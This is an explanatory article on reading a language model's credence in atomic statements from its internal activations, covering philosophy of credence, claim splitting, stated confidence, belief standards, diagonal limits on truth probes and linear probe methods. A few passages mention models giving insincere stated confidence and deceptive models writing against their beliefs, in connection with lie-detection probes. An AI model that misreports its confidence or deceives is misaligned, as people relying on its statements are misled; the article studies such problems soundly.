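# Epistemic interpretability: measuring a language model's credence in atomic statements from its internal representations

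## Credence, atomic statements and the inside of a language model

Epistemic interpretability is the attempt to measure how probable a language model considers a claim, using the numbers the model computes internally rather than the text it writes. Researchers give the model a short statement, record some of those numbers while the model processes it, and convert them into a single figure between 0 and 1. If these figures were reliable, they could reveal an assertion the model has little confidence in, or the weak step in a long argument. Researchers have not settled whether the figures are reliable or what exactly they measure.

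A short medical argument will make the terms concrete:

- Magnesium deficiency raises migraine risk.
- Many migraine patients are deficient in magnesium.
- Oral supplements correct the deficiency.
- Therefore, oral magnesium reduces migraine attacks.

The argument is only an illustration, and all credences attached to it, here and later, are invented.

### Credence

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, given as a number from 0 to 1. The philosopher David Chalmers describes it as the numerical counterpart of belief in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Someone with credence 0.25 in rain today thinks the chance of rain is one in four. A model might have credence 0.8 that magnesium deficiency raises migraine risk, 0.6 that many patients are deficient and 0.9 that supplements correct the deficiency.

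Credence differs from truth. Whether supplements correct the deficiency does not depend on anyone's credence, and a credence of 0.9 in a false statement may have been reasonable given the evidence. Credences across many statements can be tested for calibration, which requires, for example, that about 80% of the statements given a credence of 0.8 are true.

Credence also differs from belief in the everyday, all-or-nothing sense. *The relationship between belief and credence* (Jackson, 2020) describes three options for belief: believe, disbelieve or withhold judgement. Jackson believes both that 1 + 1 = 2 and that tomorrow will be sunny, but has a credence of about 0.9999 in the first and 0.9 in the second. The lottery paradox is a problem for the view that belief is just credence above some threshold. In a fair lottery with 100 tickets and one winning ticket, one's credence that any given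 ticket will lose is 0.99. If the threshold is 0.95, one believes of each ticket that it will lose. Combining those beliefs, one believes that every ticket will lose, which one knows to be false. Philosophers disagree about which step to give up. When judging an argument, rounding each premise up to "believed" before combining them discards the doubt that builds up across the premises.

Credence is most easily confused with next-token probability, which is the probability a language model gives to each token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) that might come next. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, point out that these probabilities are about which piece of text follows which, whereas the credences that researchers attribute to models are about films, medicine and any other subject. For example, if a model gives "risk" a probability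 of 0.6 after "Magnesium deficiency raises migraine", the other 0.4 may go to words such as "frequency" and "severity", which would not indicate any doubt about magnesium. A model can also give a high probability to the words of a false statement because people often repeat it.

This rests on the distinction between sentences and propositions. On the standard view set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief*, a proposition is the set of possible worlds in which it is true, and a sentence is a piece of syntax that expresses it. "Being short of magnesium makes migraine more likely" expresses roughly the same proposition as the first premise above, so the two should get the same credence. But the model receives two different strings and computes different numbers for them.

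### Atomic statements

In formal logic, atomic sentences are those not built out of other sentences, and words like "and", "not" and "if" build larger sentences from them. Ordinary prose has no fixed set of atomic sentences. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) borrows from Bertrand Russell's logical atomism and defines an atomic claim as an indivisible minimal fact that gives either a property of an individual or a relationship between individuals. The claim should also be verifiable, make sense out of context and keep enough information to avoid conflict with the original text. *VeriFact* (2025), a system for checking AI-written clinical text against patients' records, turns similar ideas into an instruction that each claim make one assertion, with a subject, a predicate and an object, and contain no ambiguous pronouns.

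Suppose a health column reads: "Low magnesium makes migraines more likely, and many sufferers have it. Tablets fix that, so they should cut attacks." A splitter, now usually another language model given an instruction and a few examples, breaks the text at "and" and "so". It then replaces "it", "that" and "they" with what they refer to. The result is the four statements of the migraine argument. Splitting text this way makes it possible to locate an error. *VeriFact*'s sample text has Einstein winning the Nobel prize in 1968 for the photoelectric effect, and putting the date in a separate claim confines the error to that claim.

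How far to split a statement is less clear than the definitions suggest. Gunjal and Durrett (2024) note in *Molecular Facts* that work on language models seldom defines "atomic fact" rigorously, and report that the average number of claims extracted from a biography ranges from 20.2 to 32.9, depending on the method. In their example, the statement that an athlete won a medal at the European Championships in 1986 can stay whole or become three facts about the medal, the venue and the date. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) compared several methods on two sentences and found that none split a date into day, month and year, while many kept "captivate and inspire" as one unit. The worked examples in the prompt seemed to affect the split more than the written definition did.

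Splitting a text into smaller statements can remove what one wanted to check. The health column contained the word "so", which is missing from the four separate statements. *MedSNIP* (Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) studied this loss in 276 medical answers that an earlier project had divided into 5,755 atomic claims. Annotators regrouped the claims by hand into 2,524 "snippets", keeping together, for instance, a laboratory value and its reference range. GPT-5.4 then judged each atom and snippet as true or false without seeing the rest of the answer. On causal and conditional chains, its F1 score for catching false units, which balances missed errors against false alarms, rose from 0.304 with atoms to 0.387 with snippets. Clearer wording accounted for only about a quarter of that gain. Some weaker models did worse with automatically generated snippets than with atoms. A larger unit can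 also hide a false claim among true ones, which is a reason to keep that claim separate.

In practice, an atomic statement is a sentence that makes one claim and that nobody needs to split further for the task at hand. A reader checking the overall migraine argument can leave "Magnesium deficiency raises migraine risk" whole. A reviewer of the medical literature would probably want to separate "deficient people have more migraines" from "the deficiency causes them", and to know what "many" means in the second premise. Neither way of splitting the argument captures the inference marked by "so". That requires either a separate statement that the conclusion follows from the premises or a conditional credence, which is the credence in the conclusion on the supposition that the premises are true.

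### Tokens, layers and activations

To process a statement, a language model first cuts it into tokens. The network maps each token to a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, every token position has its own running vector, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from this vector and adds its own result to it:

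hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + fₗ

Here hₗ is the vector that arrives at layer l for a given token position, and fₗ is what the layer computes from that position and earlier ones. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. A ten-token sentence passing through 32 layers produces 320 such vectors, and each is several thousand numbers long even in a small model.

After the last layer, a linear map turns the final vector into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax formula then converts logits into probabilities:

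pₖ = exp(xₖ/T) / Σᵢ exp(xᵢ/T)

where xₖ is the logit of token k. The user sets T, the temperature. Low values pile the probability onto the leading tokens and high values spread it out.

Reading a credence requires choosing among the 320 vectors. Position matters because each vector can reflect only its own token and the tokens before it. The vector above "Magnesium" holds nothing about the later word "migraine", but the vector above the last token can reflect the whole statement. For example, in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) recorded the residual stream at every layer, at the last token of the prompt and the last token of the answer. A probe (a small classifier trained on activations) takes one of these vectors and returns a number.

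Training fixes a model's weights, but the model computes new activations for every input. Chalmers relates this to the distinction between dispositional beliefs, which people keep even while asleep, such as the belief that Paris is the capital of France, and occurrent judgements, which are active at a given moment. On this view, weights would encode dispositional beliefs and activations would encode occurrent judgements. A number computed from activations therefore applies to one statement in one context, and may change if the preceding text changes.

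### Measuring confidence from the output

Keeling and Street describe three simpler ways to estimate credence that need only the model's output. The first is to ask the model "How confident are you that Fincher directed Fight Club?" and treat its reply, such as "75%", as its credence. The second is to ask a hundred times who directed the film and count the answers. If 95 replies name David Fincher, that suggests a credence near 0.95; if 40 do, with the rest split between Sofia Coppola and Quentin Tarantino, it suggests about 0.4. The third is to write "Fincher directed Fight Club. True or False?" and read off the probability of the token "True". The first two methods have the large advantage of working on commercial models whose internals outsiders cannot see.

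Keeling and Street doubt that any of these methods reliably tracks credence. A single reply is one random draw from the replies the model might have given. Counting replies gives results that depend on the temperature and sampling rule, and a rule that keeps only the most probable tokens will make any model look confident. They argue that sampling from the full distribution at temperature 1 removes this distortion, but nobody has explained why the resulting frequencies should match a credence. The probability of "True" belongs to a token, so the gap between text and proposition applies here too.

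Language models' stated confidence is often far too high. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found average stated confidence 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above the confidence implied by token probabilities on the same questions. The conditions were hard (one model, Gemma-3-4B, got only 15.7% of answers right), so the size of the gap may differ in stronger systems. How stated confidence compares with token probability also depends on the language. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), the average gap between confidence and accuracy on a general knowledge test in African languages was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probability, while in English the two measures did about equally well.

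Token probability and stated confidence also depend on the wording of the prompt. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held each model's answer fixed and changed only the text before it. The average probability of the answer's tokens was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, the change reversed whether stated confidence or token probability was better calibrated. This also counts against treating token probability as a neutral standard. In the same study, stated confidence barely distinguished correct answers from plausible wrong ones. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that stated confidence shifts with the phrasing of the request, though less so in larger models.

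Verbal hedges are not much more reliable. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested whether phrases like "I think" correspond to a stable level of confidence in 13 models, estimating confidence from agreement across samples. For GPT-5, the confidence levels learned for these phrases on one task were off by an average of 0.11 within that task and 0.26 on other tasks.

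A stated percentage may also be insincere, because a model may produce the percentage that a careful expert would give, or the one its training rewarded. Keeling and Street cite the point that a model could be well calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person. Miao and Ungar showed that the stated number can be only weakly related to anything else. They moved Mistral-7B's average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 65% up to 99%, or down to 23%, by adding a fixed vector to its activations, in a setting where the model did not attempt the problems.

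In the same study, Miao and Ungar trained a linear probe to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly over 50 attempts. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output correlated with actual accuracy at 0.80 when they grouped questions into bins, even though the prompt never mentioned confidence. The direction in activation space for this signal was almost at right angles to the direction for stated confidence. They conclude that the information is present but the model fails to report it, which would be a reason to look inside the model. That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because a correlation of 0.80 means that the scores rise with accuracy, not that a score of 0.7 means 70%. The probe also predicted the model's success at answering questions, which is different from its credence in a statement that someone else has written.

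### The name and its nearest relative

"Epistemic interpretability" has no settled meaning. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) used the term for how well a model made of explicit rules agrees with the user's existing knowledge of its subject. Its example is a rule that temperatures rise on odd-numbered days and fall on even-numbered ones. Anyone can understand and apply the rule, but it conflicts with what people know about weather, so its epistemic interpretability is low. Measuring a language model's credences is a separate task, which could in principle succeed completely even if the model's beliefs were mostly false.

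The closest established programme is Chalmers's propositional interpretability, which explains an AI system in terms of propositional attitudes such as belief, desire and credence. Chalmers argues that an explanation must identify both the proposition a system represents and the system's attitude towards it. Finding the active concepts is not enough to identify the proposition, because *kill* and *humans* are active in both "Kill humans" and "Don't kill humans". The attitude matters because a system that represents a war may be recording that one has broken out or aiming to start one.

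Chalmers's long-term goal is thought logging, in which a second system would take the computational facts about an AI and list its attitudes as they change. A sample entry, for a chess player, reads "Judge (credence 0.8): If I move Qf8, I will win". A complete log is impossible if a system that believes *p* also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*, so Chalmers suggests logging only active judgements, or letting the user query particular ones. Reading credences in a chosen list of statements resembles the query version. Chalmers also proposes reason logging, which would link an attitude to the earlier attitudes that helped produce it. Such links could show whether a model's credence in the migraine argument's conclusion rests on the three premises or on a remembered clinical trial.

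On Chalmers's view, none of this requires the model to have a mind. One can define "generalized" attitudes loosely enough that a thermostat has the goal of reaching 70 degrees, and still use them to explain behaviour. He is more cautious about standard probes, which require a separate training run for each proposition and prior knowledge of whether it is true. It is also not obvious how to extend them from belief-like states to probabilities.

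Other philosophers have questioned the goal itself. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026) revives an old argument of W. V. O. Quine and Donald Davidson. If a system's attitudes are whatever best makes sense of its behaviour and internal organisation, several incompatible sets of attitudes may fit equally well, and a thought log would then partly record the interpreter's choices. Possible replies are to reject that theory of attitudes or to find constraints strict enough to single out one set. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) object that probes are too coarse to distinguish believing a claim from accepting it, which is treating it as good enough to act on. For example, when a user has already bought magnesium tablets and asks only about the dose, a model might answer as if supplements correct the deficiency without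 having much credence that they do. Friedman and Duede propose varying the context and the practical stakes to see whether the model still treats the claim as true.

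## When an internal reading counts as a credence

A probe returns a number for any sentence a model processes, whether or not the model has a credence in it. Calling that number a credence assumes that the model has credences and that the number measures them. Philosophers dispute both assumptions, and some have asked whether researchers who talk about a model's "confidence" mean the word literally.

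### Three claims about attributing credence

Keeling and Street argue that researchers mean it literally when they attribute credences to language models. Researchers run experiments to support these attributions, which suggests they think there is a fact to discover. The attributions could be shorthand for next-token probabilities, but then they would cover only claims about which text follows which. They could also be shorthand for a useful, well-calibrated number. However, researchers often say they want honest models, whose reports match their internal states, and a calibrated number is not enough for that.

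It is less clear whether the credences exist. Keeling and Street use "credence" in the mentalist sense, for a real state that combines with a system's goals to cause its behaviour. Economists often use a behaviourist sense instead, in which a credence is a formal construct derived from consistent choices. Keeling and Street think researchers cannot mean the behaviourist sense, because the evidence researchers cite is reported confidence and counts of answers, not choices. A computer could have mentalist credences if a state counts as a credence because of its role in a computation, and not because of the material the computation runs on.

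The main argument that models have credences is an inference to the best explanation. Some models can move through a simulated environment by text commands and then describe its layout. Degrees of confidence about where things are would explain this, but so might statistical patterns in language. Probes that predict truth better than chance add some evidence, since they show that activations contain information about truth. Keeling and Street point out that this information need not be a belief. If a model's desires were stronger for true propositions, a probe that read its desires would also predict truth. Beliefs also need not come in degrees. A model might sort statements only into true and false, and a probe would still output values between 0 and 1.

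Their third claim is that current measurements may fail even if models have credences. Besides the effects of temperature and sampling, there is no agreed rule for getting from token probabilities to a credence. Suppose a model's credence that Fincher directed Fight Club is the probability of "Yes" when someone asks. That leaves out "sure" and "absolutely". Adding these still leaves some probability on irrelevant tokens such as "triangle", so the totals for yes and no do not sum to 1. One can rescale:

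cr(X) = P(yes-words) / [P(yes-words) + P(no-words)]

Using the probability of "Yes" to measure a model's credence ignores answers such as "probably" and "unsure", which also express attitudes to the claim. There is no obvious formula for combining a 70% probability of "Yes" with a 12% probability of "probably". Keeling and Street conclude that existing credence attributions could be generally false. They direct these objections at output-based methods, but a method that reads activations also needs a rule that connects a vector to a degree of belief.

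### Four standards for a belief representation

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions that an internal representation should meet: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each condition to a degree, and the better it meets all four, the more useful it is to call it a belief.

Accuracy means that the readings are mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer. For credences, the test is how well they score on these questions under a strictly proper scoring rule, which gives a forecaster the best expected score only for reporting their actual credence. One such rule, the Brier score, gives a penalty of (1 − x)² for a credence of x in a true statement and x² for the same credence in a false one.

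Good scores are not enough to show that a probe measures credence, because the test statements have to be settled and unambiguous. On such statements, truth coincides with properties like "true and easy to verify online" or "accepted by the scientific community", so a probe that detected one of these properties instead would score just as well. Early probes that looked accurate did much worse once Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences.

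Even a probe that is accurate everywhere may not measure what the model believes. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) compares this to forecasting share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and reversing his advice. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but he believes the opposite and invests accordingly. Similarly, training adjusts a probe to give accurate outputs, regardless of what the model itself does with the information. True and false labels are little help in checking intermediate values, so the paper suggests telling the model that an urn holds six yellow balls and four purple ones, then checking whether the reading for "The ball drawn is purple" is close to 0.4.

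Coherence requires the readings to follow the rules of probability, at least roughly, and to stay the same when a statement is reworded without changing its meaning. The method must also work on compound sentences such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Researchers can test all this without knowing which statements are true. For example, nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but the credences in "even" and "odd" should sum to 1. Readings of 0.8 for "the cup is to the right of the dog" and 0.3 for "the dog is to the left of the cup" would be a clear failure. Coherence alone is not enough, because a representation of what most Westerners believe could be about as coherent as a representation of what the model believes.

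To test uniformity, researchers can train a probe on statements about cities and apply it unchanged to statements about plants. The model's representation of truth is not uniform if the probe works only for cities, or if the truth direction is reversed for plants. Herrmann and Levinstein describe this standard as pragmatic. A model that tracked truth differently in different subjects would have beliefs in some sense, but researchers could not read them on subjects where they did not already know the answers. Better tools might change what counts as uniform, for example by predicting which layer to read for each type of sentence. Uniformity alone is weak evidence that a direction represents truth, since a direction for formal writing style might also be the same across every subject.

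The use criterion requires the model to rely on the representation when it produces text. Researchers can test this by altering the representation and checking whether the model's output changes. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's hypothetical examples, a model has to choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple on a rainy day. If pushing the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity makes it choose the newspaper, that is evidence of use. If no such change affects its answers, the probe has probably found information that the model doesn't use. Chalmers describes a real case with a network trained on the board game Othello. When researchers changed the activations that encoded a black tile on square e4 to encode a white one, the network made moves that suited a white tile.

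Testing use is harder for beliefs in general, because behaviour also depends on goals. An honest model and a deceptive one would both benefit from true beliefs but would write different things. Use is also not specific to belief. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) applied the four standards to representations of emotion in language models and found the strongest evidence for use. Accuracy had no analogue, because there is no fact for an emotion to be right about.

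### Internal states or patterns in behaviour

Herrmann and Levinstein look for beliefs inside the model. The philosopher David Lewis set a precedent in 1974 when he asked how one could work out a man's beliefs and desires from all the physical facts about him. Chalmers groups many theories of how internal states get their content around two principles. According to the information principle, a state represents whatever it correlates with under the right conditions. According to the use principle, what a state represents depends on the processing and behaviour it drives. Many philosophers doubt that either principle is sufficient alone. Since ordinary probing relies on information and interventions rely on use, this doubt is a good reason to want both kinds of evidence.

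In Donald Davidson's version of Lewis's problem, the interpreter can use only behaviour, and Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" belongs to the same tradition. In Goldstein and Lederman's recent formulation, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if supposing that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. Researchers could then attribute beliefs to a model without finding anything inside it. Herrmann and Levinstein doubted in 2024 that this would work for language models, which produced only text and could not collect winnings from a bet.

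Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, have since turned the behavioural view into an experiment. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For every case, they used 16 prompts that asked for a probability, a rating or a decision. They then assumed that one hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 answers. For yes-or-no decisions, the assumed relationship was:

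logit Pr(yes | z) = a + b · logit(z), with b > 0

Here logit(z) is ln[z/(1 − z)], and a and b can differ between prompts. A higher z always makes "yes" more likely. Smolin and Wilder estimated z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable, and they often said "yes" only at a higher z when the same choice was presented as a bet. Replacing z with two hidden numbers did not detectably improve the predictions.

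For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive value of z. This is compatible with the poor record of stated confidence in the studies described earlier, because those studies mostly measured whether stated confidence matched accuracy. Smolin and Wilder tested whether a stated probability predicted the model's other answers, which even a badly calibrated probability can do.

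Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all of these results and still deny that the models have beliefs. One might call z a risk score. A mentalist would add that a number fitted to behaviour does not cause that behaviour. Still, researchers can check internal readings against the method's results. If a reading is the model's credence that a patient has kidney disease, it should help predict what the model decides about that patient.

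The experiment also bears on whose credence a reading measures, because it suggests that two runs of one model can have different credences. Smolin and Wilder sampled several passages of reasoning about the same case from each of two models, then asked for a probability several times after each passage. The choice of passage typically accounted for about half the variation in the answers. Readings that differ between runs therefore need not be mistaken.

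*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a position between these views. It treats calibrated probe outputs as estimates of "epistemic support" rather than direct observations of a uniquely defined credence. This more cautious description leaves open whether the model has credences in the mentalist sense. The outputs were seldom exactly coherent, but modest adjustments generally made them so.

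### Does predicting text require beliefs?

Some researchers think that a text predictor has no beliefs. Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots" in 2021, arguing that they stitch together sequences of words without reference to meaning. Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare language model only models which words are likely to follow others. He thinks it can contain knowledge as an encyclopedia does, but that we would be speaking figuratively if we said Wikipedia "knew" Burundi was south of Rwanda.

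Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses a system's goal with its way of reaching it. An investor may care only about profit, but she still needs beliefs about companies to make a profit. Likewise, a model whose training rewards only prediction might track truth because doing so improves its predictions. They compare this to evolution, which selects for reproduction but has produced creatures that get many things right. They quote W. V. O. Quine's remark that animals whose inductions constantly fail tend to die before reproducing.

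This is a good answer to the claim that a text predictor cannot have beliefs, but it does not show that any particular model has them. Levinstein and Herrmann cite evolutionary models in which misperceiving the payoffs of an interaction is an advantage, and others in which learning about the environment before acting is not worthwhile. They conclude that the question is largely empirical.

Text prediction seems to reward tracking truth only for some kinds of text. Knowing chemistry helps a model predict a chemistry textbook, but a model predicting a health column benefits more from knowing what columnists write about magnesium, whether or not it is true. Training could therefore produce representations of common opinion, or of what certain kinds of writer would say, alongside any representation of truth. These are among the properties that researchers could mistake for truth when they use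 a probe. Later training on human ratings also pushes the model towards answers that people like. Finally, the argument that prediction rewards tracking truth does not explain why a model would track it in degrees, as a credence requires.

Levinstein and Herrmann acknowledge that they have not fully answered the related worry that language models lack a model of the world. Chalmers calls it "tricky" whether a text predictor's attitudes concern the world or mainly words, but he thinks language models can represent at least the structure of the world outside language.

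### Jansma's diagonal argument

Suppose a model did track truth very well. In July 2026 Abel Jansma, who studies complex systems, argued that a probe still could not be right about every sentence. The argument, in Jansma (2026), *Truth is not a direction*, adapts a theorem of the logician Alfred Tarski. As *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (2025) states it, a consistent theory that is expressive enough cannot contain a formula Tr for which it proves, for every sentence H of its own language:

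Tr("H") ↔ H

Jansma applies the idea to this sentence: "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE." There are two possibilities:

- The probe outputs FALSE. The sentence is then true, so the probe is wrong.
- The probe outputs TRUE. The sentence is then false, so the probe is wrong.

An actual probe is guaranteed to get this sentence wrong, though Jansma calls the case a paradox. The probe's definite output makes the sentence either true or false, and always the opposite of what the probe indicates. Retraining does not help, because the sentence then applies to the new probe.

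Jansma also trained a simple probe on the model Qwen3.5-4B, using 120 labelled sentences, and it was 94% accurate on 36 others. It scored "This sentence is written in English" correctly, but its scores for the diagonal sentences were scattered. Jansma calls this only a toy demonstration, and the argument does not depend on it, because any scores for the diagonal sentences would have been wrong.

The argument applies to anything that classifies sentences as true or false, although the title suggests a discovery about the geometry of activations. A panel of experts would make the same mistake about a sentence that described their own verdict. The survey also notes that Tarski's result does not rule out truth predicates for a restricted language, or partial ones that need not work for every sentence. A probe that worked on every ordinary claim about magnesium and migraine would be compatible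 with Tarski's result. Jansma agrees that probes can be useful and points out that undefinability has not seriously hindered mathematics.

Replacing true and false with a score between 0 and 1 resolves some of these paradoxes, but not all. "This sentence is not true" can consistently have the score ½, because its score x must equal 1 − x. But "This sentence has truth score less than 0.5" has no consistent score. If its score is below 0.5, the sentence is true and should score 1. Otherwise it is false and should score 0. Allowing only continuous functions of the score excludes such sentences, but it also rules out exact statements about scores.

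The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presents a more sophisticated proposal, a probabilistic logic that it describes as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. But Jansma notes that an ordinary probe does not implement a graded theory of truth just because its outputs lie between 0 and 1.

### Aiming at belief instead of truth

A natural reply to Jansma is that a credence reading is meant to track the model's credence rather than the truth, so it is correct if it matches that credence, even when the model is mistaken or undecided. This handles the original sentence. A model that does not know the probe's output could reasonably have a credence of 0.5 in that sentence, and a reading of 0.5 would then be correct whether the sentence was true or false.

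The problem returns if the model can work out its own reading. Its credence in "The reading for this sentence is below 0.5" should then be 1 if the reading is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so the reading is wrong either way. But the model would have to predict a probe's output on activations it is still computing, so this case is unlikely to matter much in practice.

Sentences about credences create a different difficulty. Mahtani (2014), in *Michael Caie's 'Calibration and Probabilism'*, discusses a sentence that is true exactly when an agent called Annie has a credence in it below 0.5. The sentence is true if her credence is 0.3 and false if it is 0.8. Caie showed that if Annie is certain of how the sentence works, no credence in it can be calibrated. A perfect reading of her credence would therefore still look inaccurate, even though the sentence can be true without contradiction and her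 credences can obey the rules of probability. *Self-referential probability*, a thesis on such sentences, adds that seemingly harmless principles about introspection can conflict with the axioms of probability. Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy standard avoids these cases because it applies only to settled facts that the model should know.

Being undecided is a more common problem. Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, argues that a rational agent should suspend judgement about a sentence much like Annie's. Suspending judgement is not obviously the same as having a credence of 0.5. Someone about to toss a fair coin has good grounds for a credence of 0.5 in heads, while someone who has never considered a question may have no credence at all. A probe outputs a number in both cases. Chalmers suggests that a model whose verdict depends on the prompt may be making different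 judgements at different times. A reading near 0.5 could therefore indicate a well-founded credence, an unstable one or no credence. Rewording the statement would help identify the unstable cases, and a statement about a draw from an urn with equal numbers of two colours would provide a well-founded 0.5 for comparison.

The reply also makes readings harder to check. A label is enough to check a probe for truth, but a probe for belief can be right to give a false statement a high reading. If oral supplements turned out not to correct magnesium deficiency, a reading of 0.9 for the premise that they do could mean that the model believes a falsehood or that the probe has failed. Herrmann and Levinstein would identify the representation using facts that the model almost certainly knows, then apply it to doubtful claims. That depends on uniformity, which may not hold. Evidence from use would be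 more direct, for example if lowering the activation along the truth direction made the model stop recommending tablets to deficient patients.

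## Probes trained on labelled true and false statements

Most research on internal readings uses supervised probes. Researchers collect statements they know to be true or false, record a model's activations on each one, and train a classifier to distinguish the true from the false. In capable models, these probes separate simple facts from simple falsehoods almost perfectly, but they often fail when statements differ from the training set in form, difficulty or source.

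### Collecting statements and activations

The statements need undisputed labels. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) built a set of 6,084 sentences about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. Many later studies have reused it. For most topics, they took true statements from the rows of a table and made false ones by substituting a value from another row. For example, they changed "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" to "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34".

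Researchers run each statement through the model and store the activation at the last token, usually the full stop, because that activation can reflect the whole sentence. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) found support for this choice. They gave Llama-2-13B a prompt ending in the false claim that Chicago is in Canada, and replaced activations one at a time with those from a run where the city was Toronto. Replacing the activations at the end of the statement was one of the few changes that shifted the model towards answering "TRUE".

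The layer also matters. A common method is to compare how far apart the true and false groups are with how spread out each group is. For one coordinate of the activation vector, and groups of equal size, the ratio of between-class to within-class variance is:

R = [(m₁ − m₀)/2]² / [(s₁² + s₀²)/2]

Here m₁ and m₀ are the coordinate's averages for true and false statements, and s₁² and s₀² are its variances within each group. If the averages are 3 and 1 and both variances are 0.5, R is 2. If both variances rise to 4, R falls to 0.25 and the groups overlap heavily. Researchers average R over all coordinates and choose the layer with the highest average. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) used this method to choose layer 12 for Llama-3-8B.

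Finally, they fit a classifier to the stored vectors. For a linear probe, the reading is:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The activation is h, and b is a constant that shifts the cut-off. The vector w has one weight per coordinate and is the probe's estimate of the truth direction. The sigmoid function σ maps any score to a value between 0 and 1. Researchers usually train the probe on all topics but one and test it on the topic they left out, to check that it has not just memorised facts about, say, cities.

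### Four classifiers

Logistic regression chooses w and b to maximise the probability that the formula gives to the training labels. A linear support vector machine (SVM) finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the true and false statements. Its raw output is a distance from that boundary, so researchers then fit a sigmoid to convert it to a probability, which is called Platt scaling. Marks and Tegmark's mass-mean probe needs no optimisation because w is the average activation of the true statements minus that of the false ones. Azaria and Mitchell used a small neural network with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. Its boundary can be curved, so it has no single truth direction.

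An example with invented two-dimensional activations shows how the linear methods can disagree:

| Statement | Label | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Iron is a metal | true | (2, 1) |
| Iron is a gas | false | (0, 0) |
| The city of Paris is in France | true | (2, 3) |
| The city of Paris is in Japan | false | (0, 2) |

The true statements average (2, 2) and the false ones (0, 1), so the mass-mean direction is (2, 1). Placing the boundary halfway between the averages gives b = −3.5. The reading for "Iron is a metal" is σ(4 + 1 − 3.5) = σ(1.5), or about 0.82. The widest gap between the true and false statements runs from 0 to 2 on the first coordinate, so the SVM puts its boundary at 1 and ignores the second coordinate. On data this cleanly separated, logistic regression ends up with the same boundary as the SVM unless the researcher penalises large weights.

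Suppose "Many migraine patients are deficient in magnesium" produces the activation (0.8, 2.9). The mass-mean score is 1.6 + 2.9 − 3.5 = 1, which gives a reading of 0.73. The SVM classifies the statement as false because 0.8 is less than 1. In the table, the longer sentences are 2 higher on the second coordinate whether or not they are true, so the 2.9 may mostly reflect length, which raises the mass-mean reading without being evidence of truth.

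Marks and Tegmark wanted to find the direction along which the model itself represents truth, and in the example the mass-mean probe finds it, despite having the worse boundary. Changing a statement from false to true moves the activation by (2, 1), which is exactly the mass-mean direction. Logistic regression and the SVM give a different direction because they compensate for interference from length. When new statements resemble the training data, the mass-mean probe can also get the better boundary by using w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), where μ₁ and μ₀ are the two average activations and Σ is the covariance within the groups. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions along which activations vary a lot for reasons unrelated to truth.

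Marks and Tegmark tested the directions by adding them to Llama-2-13B's activations while it labelled Spanish translations as true or false. A score of 0 meant the addition had no effect, and a score of 1 meant the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as true ones. With probes trained on statements about cities and their negations, the mass-mean direction scored 0.85 and the logistic regression direction 0.33, although the two were similarly accurate as classifiers. A direction can therefore classify statements accurately but have little influence on the model's output.

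The example also shows why a probe's output is not automatically a credence. Doubling w and b leaves every classification unchanged but raises the output for the magnesium statement from 0.73 to 0.88.

### What AUROC measures

Studies of probes report either accuracy or AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen false one. Suppose two true statements get 0.9 and 0.6, and two false ones get 0.7 and 0.2. The true statement gets the higher reading in three of the four true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. An AUROC of 1 means the true statement gets the higher reading in every pair, 0.5 is what guessing would achieve, and 0 means the false statement gets the higher reading in every pair.

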